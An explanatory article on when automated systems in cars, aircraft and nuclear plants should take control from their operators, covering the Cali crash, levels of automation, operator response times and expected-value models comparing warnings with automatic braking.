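# When machines take control from their operators: authority in time-critical situations

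## What does it mean for a machine to take control?

Some machines act without waiting for their operator, and some act against the operator's input. Many cars brake by themselves when the driver has not reacted to a vehicle ahead. Some fighter aircraft pull up on their own to avoid hitting the ground, and some airliners block commands that would take them outside their safe range of flight. Designers build such systems mostly for emergencies, when a person may notice the danger too late or have no time to respond. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have disagreed about them for decades. A machine that steps in can prevent an accident that its operator could not, but it can also misread the situation, and the operator usually still has to answer for the result.

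### The crash near Cali

Toshiyuki Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, bases his case for such machines partly on an accident in which no machine intervened. On the night of 20 December 1995, American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757 from Miami, was descending towards Cali in Colombia. According to the *Cali Accident Report* (1996) by Aeronautica Civil, Colombia's aviation authority, the crew accepted a controller's offer of a more direct approach, which left them short of time and too high. To descend faster, they extended the speed brakes, panels on the wings that cut lift and add drag. One of the pilots then selected the wrong radio beacon in the flight computer. The aircraft turned off course and, after a second turn, headed towards high ground.

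The ground proximity warning sounded at 21:41:15, thirteen seconds before the cockpit recording ended. The pilots did almost everything right. Within two seconds the engines were accelerating, and the first officer raised the nose until the stall warning came on, which put the wing near its maximum lift. But the speed brakes were still extended. Neither pilot noticed, the cockpit had few cues to alert them, and the airline's escape procedure did not mention the brakes. The aircraft hit a mountain near its summit, killing 159 of the 163 people on board.

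An initial performance study for the investigators estimated that, had the crew retracted the speedbrakes one second after starting the escape, the aircraft could have been climbing through a point 150 feet above where it first struck. Aeronautica Civil wrote that in that case it "may well have cleared the trees". On the ground, with the 757's automatic speedbrake feature in use, pushing a thrust lever forward stowed the panels, but in flight it had no effect on them.

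Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, describes this as a case of a computer giving no active help simply because nobody had asked it to. He argues that full thrust and extended speed brakes contradict each other, and that hardly any situation calls for both. A machine that detects the contradiction can therefore determine which setting is out of date, and could change it to fit what the pilot now wants. Inagaki states that such a mechanism could have prevented the crash, a slightly stronger claim than the investigators' "may well".

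Pilots of the 757 and 767 told the investigators that they sometimes need to run the engines above idle with the brakes out, for instance to feed the anti-icing system during a descent, but nobody could identify a need for the brakes at maximum power. Boeing's engineers objected to automatic retraction because it would pitch the nose down. The pilot would probably pull back to correct, and the pull combined with the rising thrust could swing the nose up too far. This side effect could be managed, since at least eight jet types, among them the Airbus A330 and A340 and the Fokker F28 and F100, already stowed the brakes automatically at full thrust. However, the types with electronic flight controls also had features to compensate for the pitch change.

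Aeronautica Civil asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to study automatic retraction of the speed brakes for existing aircraft and to require it on new types. In 1996 the NTSB, the American accident investigator, made the same two recommendations. *Boeing 757-223*, the FAA's page on the accident, credits Cali with leading to a different measure, a requirement for terrain awareness and warning systems. An earlier warning would have given the crew more time, but they would still have had to retract the speed brakes themselves.

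### Authority, and who moves it

In this research, authority is the power to decide on a control action and carry it out, and responsibility is having to answer for the result. A person can have one without the other, though people tend to assume that they belong together. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, for example, requires every driver to have the vehicle under control "in all circumstances", and so treats the person responsible for the car as the one with authority over it. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, consider an operator who has full formal authority but almost no time to use it. They doubt that it is wise to blame such a person for an accident just because they nominally had authority.

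A person and a machine can divide a task in two basic ways, sharing and trading, terms that Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, takes from the American engineer Thomas Sheridan. In sharing, both work on the same function at the same time. Power steering adds to the driver's strength, a lane-keeping system adds some torque to make steering easier, and cruise control controls the speed while the driver steers. In trading, they take turns performing the function. Airline pilots, for example, usually steer the aircraft themselves during takeoff, hand more and more control to the automation during the climb and cruise, and may take some of it back for the landing.

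The main question here is who decides that control should change hands. Inagaki (2018), in *権限共有と権限委譲* (Sharing and Trading of Authority), gives the example of a driver using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. When someone in the next lane tries to merge, the driver switches the system off to let them in, adjusts the gap and switches it on again. Control changes hands twice, both times because the driver wants it to. In a machine-initiated takeover, the machine decides that control should shift and shifts it without asking. A device that retracted the speed brakes at Cali would have done this on a very small scale, by briefly taking over one lever.

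### The levels of automation

Many arrangements lie between a machine that does nothing and one that ignores its operator. Most of this literature describes them with a scale that began in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. The version below uses Inagaki's list, which includes a step he added at 6.5. The right-hand column follows from the definitions.

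| Level | What the computer does | If the human does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Lists all the possible actions | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one action | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | The machine acts |
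| 6.5 | Announces what it is about to do and does it | The machine acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The machine acts |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | The machine acts |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it so decides | The machine acts |
| 10 | Decides and does everything, ignoring the human | The machine acts |

Up to level 5, the machine may act only after the human does something, so it will not act if the operator is too confused or overloaded to respond, or is unconscious. From level 6 on, it can go ahead without a response. Inagaki therefore counts level 6 as the point at which the human can no longer be sure of holding final authority. An operator with a veto still has the last word if there is time to notice what the machine is about to do, understand it and refuse, but in an emergency there may not be.

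Inagaki, working with Makoto Itoh and Neville Moray, added level 6.5 because levels 6 and 7 both have drawbacks in an emergency. At level 6, the veto period delays the action. At level 7, the machine acts without delay, but the operator finds out only afterwards. This can lead to automation surprise, where people see the machine do something they did not order and cannot work out what it is doing or why. At level 6.5, the machine announces what it is about to do, then does it without waiting for a veto.

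Inagaki describes a computer simulation in which he and two colleagues modelled the emergency procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube in a nuclear plant and ran it at levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to finish the task, and level 7 put the least mental load on the operators. Because the operators were simulated and their reliabilities assumed, the result is better evidence that the best level depends on what one wants to minimise than that level 6 or level 7 is right for a real control room.

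One number also rarely describes a whole system. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed rating four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The warning system on Flight 965 gathered and analysed information by itself. Its "pull up" warning to the crew was a level 4 suggestion, and the system could not move the controls.

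### The case for leaving the human in charge

Human-centred automation is the principle that the human operator must keep final authority over the automation. Its best-known advocates are David Woods, who studied automation in aviation and other industries, and Charles Billings, a researcher at NASA. Billings defines it more mildly, as automation "designed to work cooperatively with human operators in pursuit of stated objectives" (quoted in the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future*, 1997). The principle conflicts with any automation above level 5 because it requires the operator to keep final authority.

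Defenders of keeping the human in command give several reasons. The most general comes from the National Research Council: no designer can foresee everything that may happen in a complex environment, so someone with experience and judgment has to be there to handle what the designer missed. Another reason is fairness, or at least consistency, since a human who bears ultimate responsibility for safety should be in command. Computers also fail, through faulty hardware, bad software or wrong data. Inagaki points out that if a fallible computer is allowed to take control on its own, the operator has to monitor it as well as do the original job.

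*Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) identifies a new class of accident, in which the automation itself played a part. When an Indian Airlines A320 crashed while landing at Bangalore, for instance, the automation had worked as designed, but in a mode that was incompatible with safe flight in those circumstances. Billings still did not think automation had made flying more dangerous. Accident rates had stayed level or fallen, and crashes into terrain had dropped sharply after ground proximity warnings arrived in 1975. These warning devices, which he praised, advised the pilot but did not fly the aircraft.

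The label "human-centred" has since become looser. *Designing Human-Centered Automation and Cockpit Displays to Enhance Pilot Situation Awareness* describes a prototype in which the automation monitors the pilot and intervenes when needed, the reverse of the usual arrangement in airliners. Its developers call this human-centred because it keeps the pilot busy flying, which preserves skill and attention.

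### Rouse's objection and situation-adaptive autonomy

In 1988 William Rouse, an early researcher on computer aids that adjust to their user, pointed out that people most need help when they are overloaded, which is also when they have little attention to spare for directing a helper. Someone with enough capacity to instruct and monitor the aid, he wrote, "would probably be able to perform the task with little or no aiding". If that is right, an aid that waits for instructions will tend to be available when it is least useful. Rouse concluded that in some cases the aid has to start helping without being told to.

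The laboratory evidence that Inagaki collects is mixed. In one experiment, people managed their resources better when they could choose when to switch the automation on, and in another there was a slight disadvantage when the computer made that choice. Two studies led by Harris point the other way. Leaving the choice to the human was less beneficial when workload could jump abruptly, and tired participants were less likely to switch on the automation even when they were supposed to use it. Abrupt changes in workload and fatigue look much more like the conditions of an emergency, which favours Rouse's position, although the participants were doing several laboratory tasks at once and their lives were not at stake.

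Inagaki proposes situation-adaptive autonomy, in which final authority may pass between human and machine as the situation changes, so the machine does not always have final authority. The level of automation should change with events and rise only when safety requires it. Inagaki cites mathematical work showing that safety can require level 6 or higher, and he has applied the idea to the decision whether to abandon a takeoff after an engine failure. An automatic ground collision avoidance system for combat aircraft follows the same pattern. It warns first, does not intervene if the pilot pulls up hard, and flies the recovery only if the pilot does not respond. Inagaki adds that a machine may act without an order if the operator approved such life-saving actions beforehand.

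Supporters of human-centred automation and of situation-adaptive autonomy disagree mainly about whether a designer can specify the right emergencies in advance. Inagaki thinks a takeover is easy to build if one can define the critical event clearly and detect it reliably. Billings's side would say that people die in the events nobody defined. The Cali crash is a favourable case for Inagaki, because "full thrust with the speed brakes out" is a clear condition and the pilots would have welcomed the help, although Boeing found a complication even there.

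### Two kinds of error, two strengths of protection

At Cali, the machine would have finished something the pilots wanted to do, but in other cases a machine would have to stop the operator. Inagaki and Sheridan classify control actions by whether the situation requires, allows or forbids them, and ask whether the operator is performing them. An operator who does not take a required action has failed to act, as when the Cali pilots left the speed brakes out during the escape, or when a distracted driver does not brake as the car ahead slows sharply. A mistaken action is one the situation forbids, such as steering into a lane where a faster car is coming up from behind.

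The two errors make different demands on the machine. To catch a failure to act, it monitors the traffic and checks whether the driver is braking, which a modern car can detect easily. Catching a mistaken action in time is harder, because the machine has to predict what the driver is about to do, for example from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then assess whether that would be safe. The machine also responds differently, supplying the missing action in the first case and blocking the intended one in the second. In driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers readily accepted a car that braked for them but were less willing to accept one that prevented them from changing lanes, although the blocking averted accidents better than a warning did.

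How firmly the machine intervenes is a separate choice. *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) calls an intervention hard protection if the operator cannot override it and soft protection if the operator can. In the lane-change case, a hard system ignores the driver's steering for a while. A soft system stiffens the wheel, but a driver who is sure of the manoeuvre can push through. Soft protection gives up some safety because a mistaken driver can also push through, but it lets the driver override the machine's mistakes.

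The ten-level scale does not capture this difference because it covers who decides before an action starts and what the human learns about it, but not whether the human can undo it. A car that brakes without the driver's approval is at the same level whether it releases the brakes when the driver presses the accelerator or keeps them on.

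## How much time do operators need, and how much do they have?

The case for machine-initiated takeover depends mostly on whether the operator has time to respond. A takeover helps a great deal when the operator has run out of time, but when the operator can still handle the emergency, it helps little and may get in the way.

Available time is the time left before nobody can avoid the accident any longer. Response time runs from the appearance of the hazard, or of a warning about it, to the operator's effective action. A machine has a case for acting on its own when the operator's response time is longer than the available time and the machine's is not:

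machine's response time ≤ available time < operator's response time

### A worked example

A car travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/2a = 25²/(2 × 8), or about 39 metres. At 25 m/s the car covers that distance in 1.56 seconds, so it must start braking at least that long before it would reach the obstacle.

A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to respond must therefore notice the obstacle at least 3.06 seconds before impact, when it is 77 metres away. A machine that needs 0.3 seconds can detect it as late as 1.86 seconds before impact, at 47 metres. Between those two moments, the machine can still stop the car in time, but a driver who has not yet noticed the obstacle cannot.

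The window lasts 1.2 seconds, the difference between the two response times. Speed and grip affect when it starts but not how long it lasts. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s² of deceleration, it runs from 4.63 to 3.43 seconds before impact.

Acting too late to avoid a collision can still make it less severe. A driver who notices the obstacle at 2.5 seconds starts braking 25 metres away and hits it at 15 m/s, with about a third of the car's original kinetic energy. At high speed, a driver can also often steer around an obstacle after it is too late to stop.

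### How fast drivers brake

To respond to a hazard, an operator must perceive it, judge what it means, choose what to do and move. In ordinary braking this takes roughly a second. In an influential review in 2000, Marc Green proposed response times of 0.7 to 0.75 seconds for a driver who expects to brake, 1.25 seconds for a common but unexpected signal such as brake lights, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise.

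Engström, Liu and colleagues at Waymo, which develops self-driving cars, argue against fixed figures like these in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (2022). They cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which the car ahead brakes. Average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the time gap between the cars when the leading one started to brake explained 88% of the differences between studies. Drivers with shorter gaps responded sooner.

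It is also often unclear when to start measuring response time, a difficulty that *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) raises. If two cars are approaching a red light, the second driver expects the first one's brake lights and may already be slowing down. If a car on a side road fails to give way, it was in plain view long before it became a danger. Engström and colleagues measure from the first evidence that contradicts what the driver expected. In their model, the driver acts once enough of this evidence has accumulated to pass a threshold. A low threshold produces quick responses and some overreactions, while a high one produces late responses.

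They tested this on recordings from SHRP2, an American study that followed more than 3,000 people driving their own instrumented cars for up to a year. For each rear-end crash or near crash, two annotators marked the first surprising evidence. They also marked the moment when the image of the car ahead was growing at 0.05 radians per second, by which point the driver should be sure of closing in on it. The time between the two is the ramp-up time. The best fit for 36 events was:

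response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time

A hazard that is obvious at once gets a response in 0.63 seconds, and one that takes two seconds to become clear gets a response in about 1.6 seconds. The correlation between the time a hazard takes to become clear and the response time was 0.55, so the first accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the second between events.

By a rough calculation, the image of a stopped car 1.8 metres wide, approached at 25 m/s, grows fast enough to reach the 0.05 threshold only when the gap is down to 30 metres. To stop in time, the driver in the worked example has to start braking 9 metres before that, and so has to act on an earlier clue, such as hazard lights or a queue.

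All 36 events involved drivers who were alert and watching the road, because the researchers wanted a benchmark for good human driving. They started with 60 events and removed 14 because the driver had looked away, one because the driver was drowsy and five because the driver never responded. They therefore excluded a third of the original sample for reasons that would make a machine's help most valuable.

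### How fast drivers take over from automation

Drivers take longer to respond when the car has been driving itself. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It collected 520 average takeover times, each from one experimental condition and measured from a takeover request or critical event to the driver's first intervention. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The standard deviation describes the spread between conditions, and individual drivers vary further within each one.

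Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, which gave participants no reason to hurry. The mean was 2.25 seconds when a collision was at most eight seconds away or participants were told to respond as fast as possible, and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent conditions. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat before taking over. The overall mean of 2.72 seconds therefore somewhat overstates how long drivers take to respond in a two-second emergency.

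Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time on average. Drivers were a second faster the second time they had to take over, which suggests that experiments with repeated trials underestimate how long drivers would take on the road. Age had no clear effect. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving the arms back to the controls took longer than perceiving and understanding the request. Much of the delay may therefore come from this movement, and replacing handheld screens with mounted ones could reduce it.

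Warnings shorten response times while they work, but drivers come to depend on them. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) describes an experiment in which twenty students used an adaptive cruise control that could brake only gently. In the first three trials, they had to judge for themselves when the car ahead was braking too hard for the system. In the next seven, they received an alert when this happened. In the eleventh, the car ahead braked hard but no alert came, and the students responded significantly later.

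### From seconds to minutes

Inagaki compares how much time different warnings give operators. An airliner's collision avoidance system advises the pilots to climb or descend 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, and the pilots have to respond within 5 seconds. An enhanced ground proximity warning system gives a caution 40 to 60 seconds before a conflict with terrain and a warning 20 to 30 seconds before. A collision warning in a car may come only a few seconds before impact.

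Airline pilots thus usually have several times as long as they need to begin a response, so it is reasonable to advise them and leave the flying to them. Drivers have little more than their response time and far less training. Pilots sometimes have less time too. The older warning system at Cali left the crew about thirteen seconds, and the time to decide during a takeoff shrinks as the aircraft accelerates.

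Nuclear plants are at the other end of the scale. Their designers have to settle in advance which emergency actions the safety analysis may leave to the operators and which must be automatic. In the United States they have used a standard for this, ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), from the American Nuclear Society. The first edition, of 1984, set simple timing tests with conservative margins, according to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a conference paper on the work that followed. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, give the values in the 1994 edition:

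| How often the event is likely, per reactor | Minutes to diagnose | Minutes to act | Total with one manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | 5 | 1, plus 1 per manipulation | 7 |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 | 3, plus 1 per manipulation | 14 |
| Less than once in 100 years | 20 | 5, plus 1 per manipulation | 26 |

The figures are based on simulator measurements of crews at the 95% level, so they allow for slow crews. The plant's design must give operators at least this much time. If an action is needed sooner, the designer cannot rely on operators to take it and must make it automatic.

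European regulators use a rounder number. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance for inspectors at the British nuclear regulator, sets out the principle that no human action should be necessary for about 30 minutes after a safety system starts. The figure rests on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. ONR acknowledges that it did not derive the figure from an analysis of how long operators need.

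During that period, operators should be able to start a safety system but not to switch off one that is responding correctly to a continuing signal. This is hard protection against a mistaken action, as described earlier. ONR accepts shorter times where the operator is already engaged in the task and the remedy is always the same. Its example is a crane driver, who can make most faults safe by stopping the crane.

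Lee and colleagues, who work for a Korean plant design company, think 30 minutes is too cautious for common events. If the analysis assumes that a leak runs for half an hour before anyone intervenes, the calculated accident is worse than a real one would probably be. For a break in one coolant pipe, they would count on operators to act after 7 or 14 minutes, depending on how likely such a break is. They concede that someone would first have to check whether the American standard suits Korean plants.

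Regulators have also seen plant owners count on operators too readily. In *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned of a recent increase in plants relying on people instead of automatic systems. One was Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey, where a new procedure assumed operators had 11.3 minutes to switch the emergency cooling to a different water supply after a small leak. The owner had too little evidence that they could do this in time if a particular valve failed to close, and its simulator could not reproduce that failure.

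Under later NRC (2016) review guidance, an applicant has to compare the time available with the time required and then test all the plant's crews on a simulator. Every crew's time, plus a margin, must be shorter than the time available. This applies the criterion from the start of the section to the slowest crew. If the crews cannot meet the limit, the applicant should consider automation. The current edition of the American standard, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), also covers how to calculate and validate these times.

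### Where the criterion runs into trouble

A car company cannot test every driver, and drivers vary much more than reactor crews. If the 1.5-second response time in the worked example is the median, half of the drivers who first notice the obstacle 3.06 seconds before impact will brake too late. Response times typically have a long tail on the slow side. If they follow a log-normal distribution in which one driver in twenty takes more than 2.9 seconds, one in a hundred takes more than 3.8. For 99% of drivers to stop in time, they would have to notice the obstacle 5.4 seconds before impact, when it is 134 metres away.

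Zhang and colleagues note that crashes come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that the averages in their data cannot show how common those cases are. The published averages are also too low because they leave out participants who never responded. Nearly all the studies took place in simulators, where nobody is in danger.

When the danger is a failure to act, the machine can wait until 1.86 seconds and check whether the driver is braking, rather than guess whether they will. By then, nearly everyone who was going to stop in time has started braking. If a few were still about to, the machine only brakes a moment before they would have. Waiting helps less when the danger is a mistaken action, which the machine has to predict.

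Waiting until the last moment leaves no room for error in the machine's estimate of the available time. That estimate depends on the road's grip, which the machine may not know. If it assumes 8 m/s² on a wet road that allows only 4, it brakes from 39 metres and the car still hits the obstacle at almost 18 m/s. If it assumes 4 m/s² on a dry road, it brakes when the car is 3.43 seconds from the obstacle, while an ordinary driver still has time to notice it and stop. Designers can also misjudge how operators will respond, as Boeing did with 737 MAX pilots.

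A quick response can also be the wrong one. In several of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, drivers with little time took over fast but braked or steered dangerously hard. Some of these experiments measured response time up to the moment the driver had turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way, which does not show whether the action helped. The American nuclear standard deals with mistaken actions separately from timing. As the NRC quotes it, operators may perform a safety action only where one mistaken manipulation would not take the plant beyond its design requirements.

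The Cali pilots' first action was fast enough, but they never retracted the speed brakes. An operator's response time should include everything needed for a complete and correct response, which may take much longer than the first action.

A machine's fast response can also be wrong. A car that takes 0.3 seconds to respond to a falsely detected obstacle will brake hard on an open road, and the driver behind may need 1.5 seconds to notice.

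## When is it better for the machine to act than to warn?

A machine that responds faster than its operator can still be the worse choice if it often acts on false alarms. The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and how rare real emergencies are. Inagaki argues that qualitative discussion cannot settle who should hold authority, and that the question needs mathematical models, simulations and experiments.

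### The expected-value rule

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, give a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should watch for a failure. The designer needs the prior probability of a failure (how often one is really present), the rates at which the person and the machine each miss failures and raise false alarms, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions. Written out with these terms, the expected value of giving either of them the job is:

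p × [(1 − m) × value of a catch − m × cost of a miss] + (1 − p) × [(1 − f) × value of a correct "all clear" − f × cost of a false alarm]

Here p is the prior probability, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate. The designer works this out for both candidates and picks the higher. Only m and f differ between them, so most of the terms cancel. A machine that misses fewer failures than the person but raises more false alarms is the better choice if:

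p × (person's miss rate − machine's miss rate) × M > (1 − p) × (machine's false-alarm rate − person's false-alarm rate) × F

M is the difference in value between catching a failure and missing it, and F is the difference between a correct "all clear" and a false alarm.

Suppose 1 check in 1,000 involves a failure. The person misses 5% of failures and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of normal checks, while the machine misses 1% and raises a false alarm in 0.3%. In 100,000 checks there are 100 failures, of which the machine catches 99 and the person 95, but the machine also raises about 200 more false alarms. The machine is the better choice only if the harm from a missed failure (M) is more than about 50 times the harm from a false alarm (F). If failures were ten times as common, M would only need to be more than about 5 times F.

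Sheridan and Parasuraman's rule assumes that an error has the same consequences whoever makes the decision. This is reasonable for choosing between two detectors. When a designer chooses between a warning and an automatic action, the detector is the same but the consequences differ, because a false alarm can do more harm if the car brakes than if it only beeps.

### Failures to act

Inagaki and Sheridan model this choice for a driver who has not braked although the car ahead is slowing sharply. The machine makes two checks. It judges whether the traffic situation is dangerous and, if so, whether the driver is already braking. It intervenes only if it finds danger and no braking. Let D be the probability that it detects a real danger, I the probability that it correctly recognises the driver's inaction, and R the probability that the driver responds properly to a warning. If the two checks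 fail independently of each other, the probability of preventing the accident is:

- with a warning: D × I × R
- with automatic braking: D × I

Since R cannot be more than 1, braking prevents at least as many accidents as warning. This holds however good the detector is, because the same detector triggers both. The model assumes that the alarm and the brakes work and that braking at that point is enough to avoid the crash.

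Preventing accidents is only one of the things that the machine does, and Inagaki and Sheridan also work out how often it intervenes when it should not:

| Situation | Probability of intervening | Result of a warning | Result of automatic braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger, driver not braking | D × I | The driver may respond | The car brakes |
| Danger, driver already braking | D × P(braking overlooked) | Confusion or annoyance | Slightly harder braking than the driver expects |
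| No danger, driver not braking | P(danger falsely detected) × I | Annoyance and loss of trust | A chance of a rear-end collision |

The case in the middle row is rare because braking is easy to detect. The difficulty is in the bottom row, where both kinds of intervention happen equally often but the braking does more damage.

Without that row, the argument for acting would justify acting all the time. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), which models people and software checking for errors, notes that a checker could catch every error by rejecting everything if false alarms were neither limited nor penalized. Similarly, a car that braked constantly would never run into the car in front.

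### The same comparison with rates

If D and I are both 0.99 and R is 0.7, automatic braking prevents 98% (0.99 × 0.99) of the accidents in which the driver has failed to act, and a warning prevents 69% (0.99 × 0.7).

To estimate how often the machine would intervene wrongly, suppose that a danger the driver has not noticed arises in 1 encounter with another vehicle in 100,000, and that the machine falsely detects danger in 1 safe encounter in 10,000. These rates are illustrative, and the rates for production cars have to be measured. In a million encounters there are 10 real dangers, and the machine intervenes in 9.8 of them on average. It also intervenes in about 100 safe encounters, or about ten false activations for every true one. A driver with 50 encounters a day would experience a false activation about every 200 days and a true one every five or six years.

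This detector is right 99 times out of 100 when there is danger and 9,999 times out of 10,000 when there is none. Most of its interventions are still wrong, because safe encounters vastly outnumber dangerous ones. When collision-warning systems were new, *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) showed that collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of alarms will point to a real one, even if the system detects nearly all collisions and has a low false-alarm rate.

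Over the same million encounters, braking prevents 2.9 more crashes than warning does, and it replaces 99 false warnings with 99 false brakings. Acting is the better choice only if 2.9 crashes cost more than the extra harm of those 99 brakings, so a crash must cost more than about 34 times the extra cost of a false braking over a false warning. In general, the threshold is:

false-detection rate ÷ [rate of unnoticed danger × D × (1 − R)]

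The probability I drops out because it affects the true and false interventions equally. The threshold depends heavily on the other numbers:

| Change to the example | A crash must cost more than this many times the extra cost of a false braking |
|---|---|
| None | 34 |
| 9 in 10 drivers respond to the warning | 101 |
| 3 in 10 drivers respond to the warning | 14 |
| Unnoticed danger is ten times rarer | 337 |
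| False detections are ten times rarer | 3.4 |

A threshold of 34 may be harder to pass than the severity of crashes suggests, because a false braking can itself cause a crash. If the only added harm were the chance that the car behind hits the braking car, and that collision were as bad as the one the system prevents, acting would be better than warning only if fewer than 1 in 34 false brakings, or about 3%, caused such a collision. That chance is zero on an empty road but might not be in dense motorway traffic.

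The table also shows why the case for acting is weaker when operators respond well to warnings. Airline pilots with half a minute to follow an instruction have an R close to 1, so a machine that took the controls from them would prevent few extra accidents, and it would add many false activations.

### Mistaken actions

When the driver is about to do something dangerous, Inagaki and Sheridan's machine makes its checks in the opposite order, first the driver's action and then the traffic. The probability of preventing the accident is:

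- with a warning: P(action detected) × P(danger detected) × P(driver breaks off after the warning)
- with soft protection, such as a stiffer steering wheel: P(action detected) × P(danger detected) × P(driver breaks off on feeling the resistance)
- with hard protection: P(action detected) × P(danger detected)

Hard protection is therefore at least as effective as soft protection or a warning. The equations do not show whether soft protection is more effective than a warning, because that depends on whether a stiff wheel stops more drivers than an alarm does.

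Suppose the machine detects 99% of dangers and 90% of intended lane changes, a lower figure than for braking because intentions are harder to detect. Suppose also that 70% of drivers break off after a warning and 90% do so when they feel the resistance of soft protection. If 1 lane change in 100,000 would end in a collision, ten million lane changes include 100 potential collisions. A warning prevents 62 of them, soft protection 80 and hard protection 89. If the machine misjudges 1 safe lane change in 1,000, each of the three also interferes with about 9,000 safe lane changes.

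Hard protection thus prevents nine more collisions than soft protection, but it also stops 9,000 drivers from making a safe lane change that they could otherwise have made by pushing a little harder. That is about 1,000 blocked lane changes for each extra collision prevented. This may be worthwhile if a blocked driver loses only a few seconds or misses an exit, but not if a few of those drivers were swerving to avoid something. Inagaki and Sheridan's model classes the traffic as either safe or unsafe for the action, so it does not cover a driver who steers towards an occupied lane because a child has run into the road and staying in the lane would be worse.

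Interventions that drivers see as wrong are hard to eliminate here. Inagaki and Sheridan observe that engineers tend to accept more false alarms in order to have fewer misses, and that no single threshold suits drivers who differ in skill and sense of risk. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguish two kinds of alarm that the model counts together. A false alarm occurs at random, without any threat the driver could connect it to, while an unnecessary alarm occurs when the algorithm judges a situation hazardous and the driver does not. A driver who thinks a gap is big enough may be right, but hard protection always gives priority to the machine's judgment.

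Acting can bother the driver less than warning does. When a fast car is approaching, the machine may wrongly conclude that the driver is about to change lanes. A warning then annoys a driver who had no such plan, whereas a stiffened wheel goes unnoticed because the driver is not trying to turn it. This advantage disappears if the car also sounds an alert to announce that it has stiffened the wheel, as level 6.5 would require.

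### Why waiting helps braking but not warnings

So far the comparison has assumed that warnings and actions have the same false-detection rate. This biases it against acting, because a machine that acts can wait longer before deciding.

In the earlier worked example, automatic braking can wait 1.2 seconds longer than a warning. In that time, the machine collects more measurements, and some apparent dangers disappear because the car ahead turns off or the driver brakes or steers away. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, describes a fundamental trade-off for collision warnings. An earlier alert gives the driver a better chance of avoiding the hazard but is more likely to be unnecessary, and frequent unnecessary alerts reduce trust in the system.

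A standard model of detection shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the machine averages many sensor readings whose errors are random, independent and normally distributed. To detect 99% of dangers while falsely detecting danger in only 1 safe encounter in 10,000, the average reading in a dangerous situation must lie about 6.05 standard deviations above the average in a safe one (2.33 for the detection rate plus 3.72 for the false-detection rate). With half as many readings, the noise in the average grows by a factor of √2, so the separation shrinks to 4.28 standard deviations. To keep detecting 99% of dangers, the machine must lower its threshold to 1.95 standard deviations above the safe average, and it then falsely detects danger in about 1 safe encounter in 40.

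The driver with 50 encounters a day would hear more than one false warning a day, compared with one false braking every 200 days. Automatic braking would then prevent more accidents and intervene wrongly about 250 times less often, so it would be the better choice unless one false braking did more harm than 250 false warnings.

Real sensors gain less from waiting, because many of their errors are not random. If a metal sign looks like a stopped car in one radar reading, it will probably look like one in the next. Waiting still reduces errors, but a warning cannot take advantage of this. If it waits as long as the braking does, the driver has 0.3 seconds to respond, and R falls almost to zero.

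A designer can deliberately choose how to trade unnecessary alerts against collisions. Kuchar (1997), in *Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles*, uses models of the sensors, the vehicle and the driver's response to plot one against the other for each possible alert threshold. The same method can compare braking with swerving as ways to avoid a collision.

The designer can also combine the two, so that the machine warns early and brakes at the last moment if the driver has not responded. The braking then keeps its low false-activation rate, and drivers who heed the warning can stop more gently. The early warning still produces all the false alarms that come with deciding early. The system can reduce these by checking whether the driver is paying attention as well as whether the driver is braking. A project described by the Volpe Center, a US government transport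 research institute, planned to delay the alarm or make it less intrusive while the driver was watching the car ahead. If drivers are inattentive in one encounter in ten, and nearly all the unnoticed dangers arise in those encounters, a perfect attention monitor would remove nine false alarms in ten and very few true ones.

### Errors that coincide

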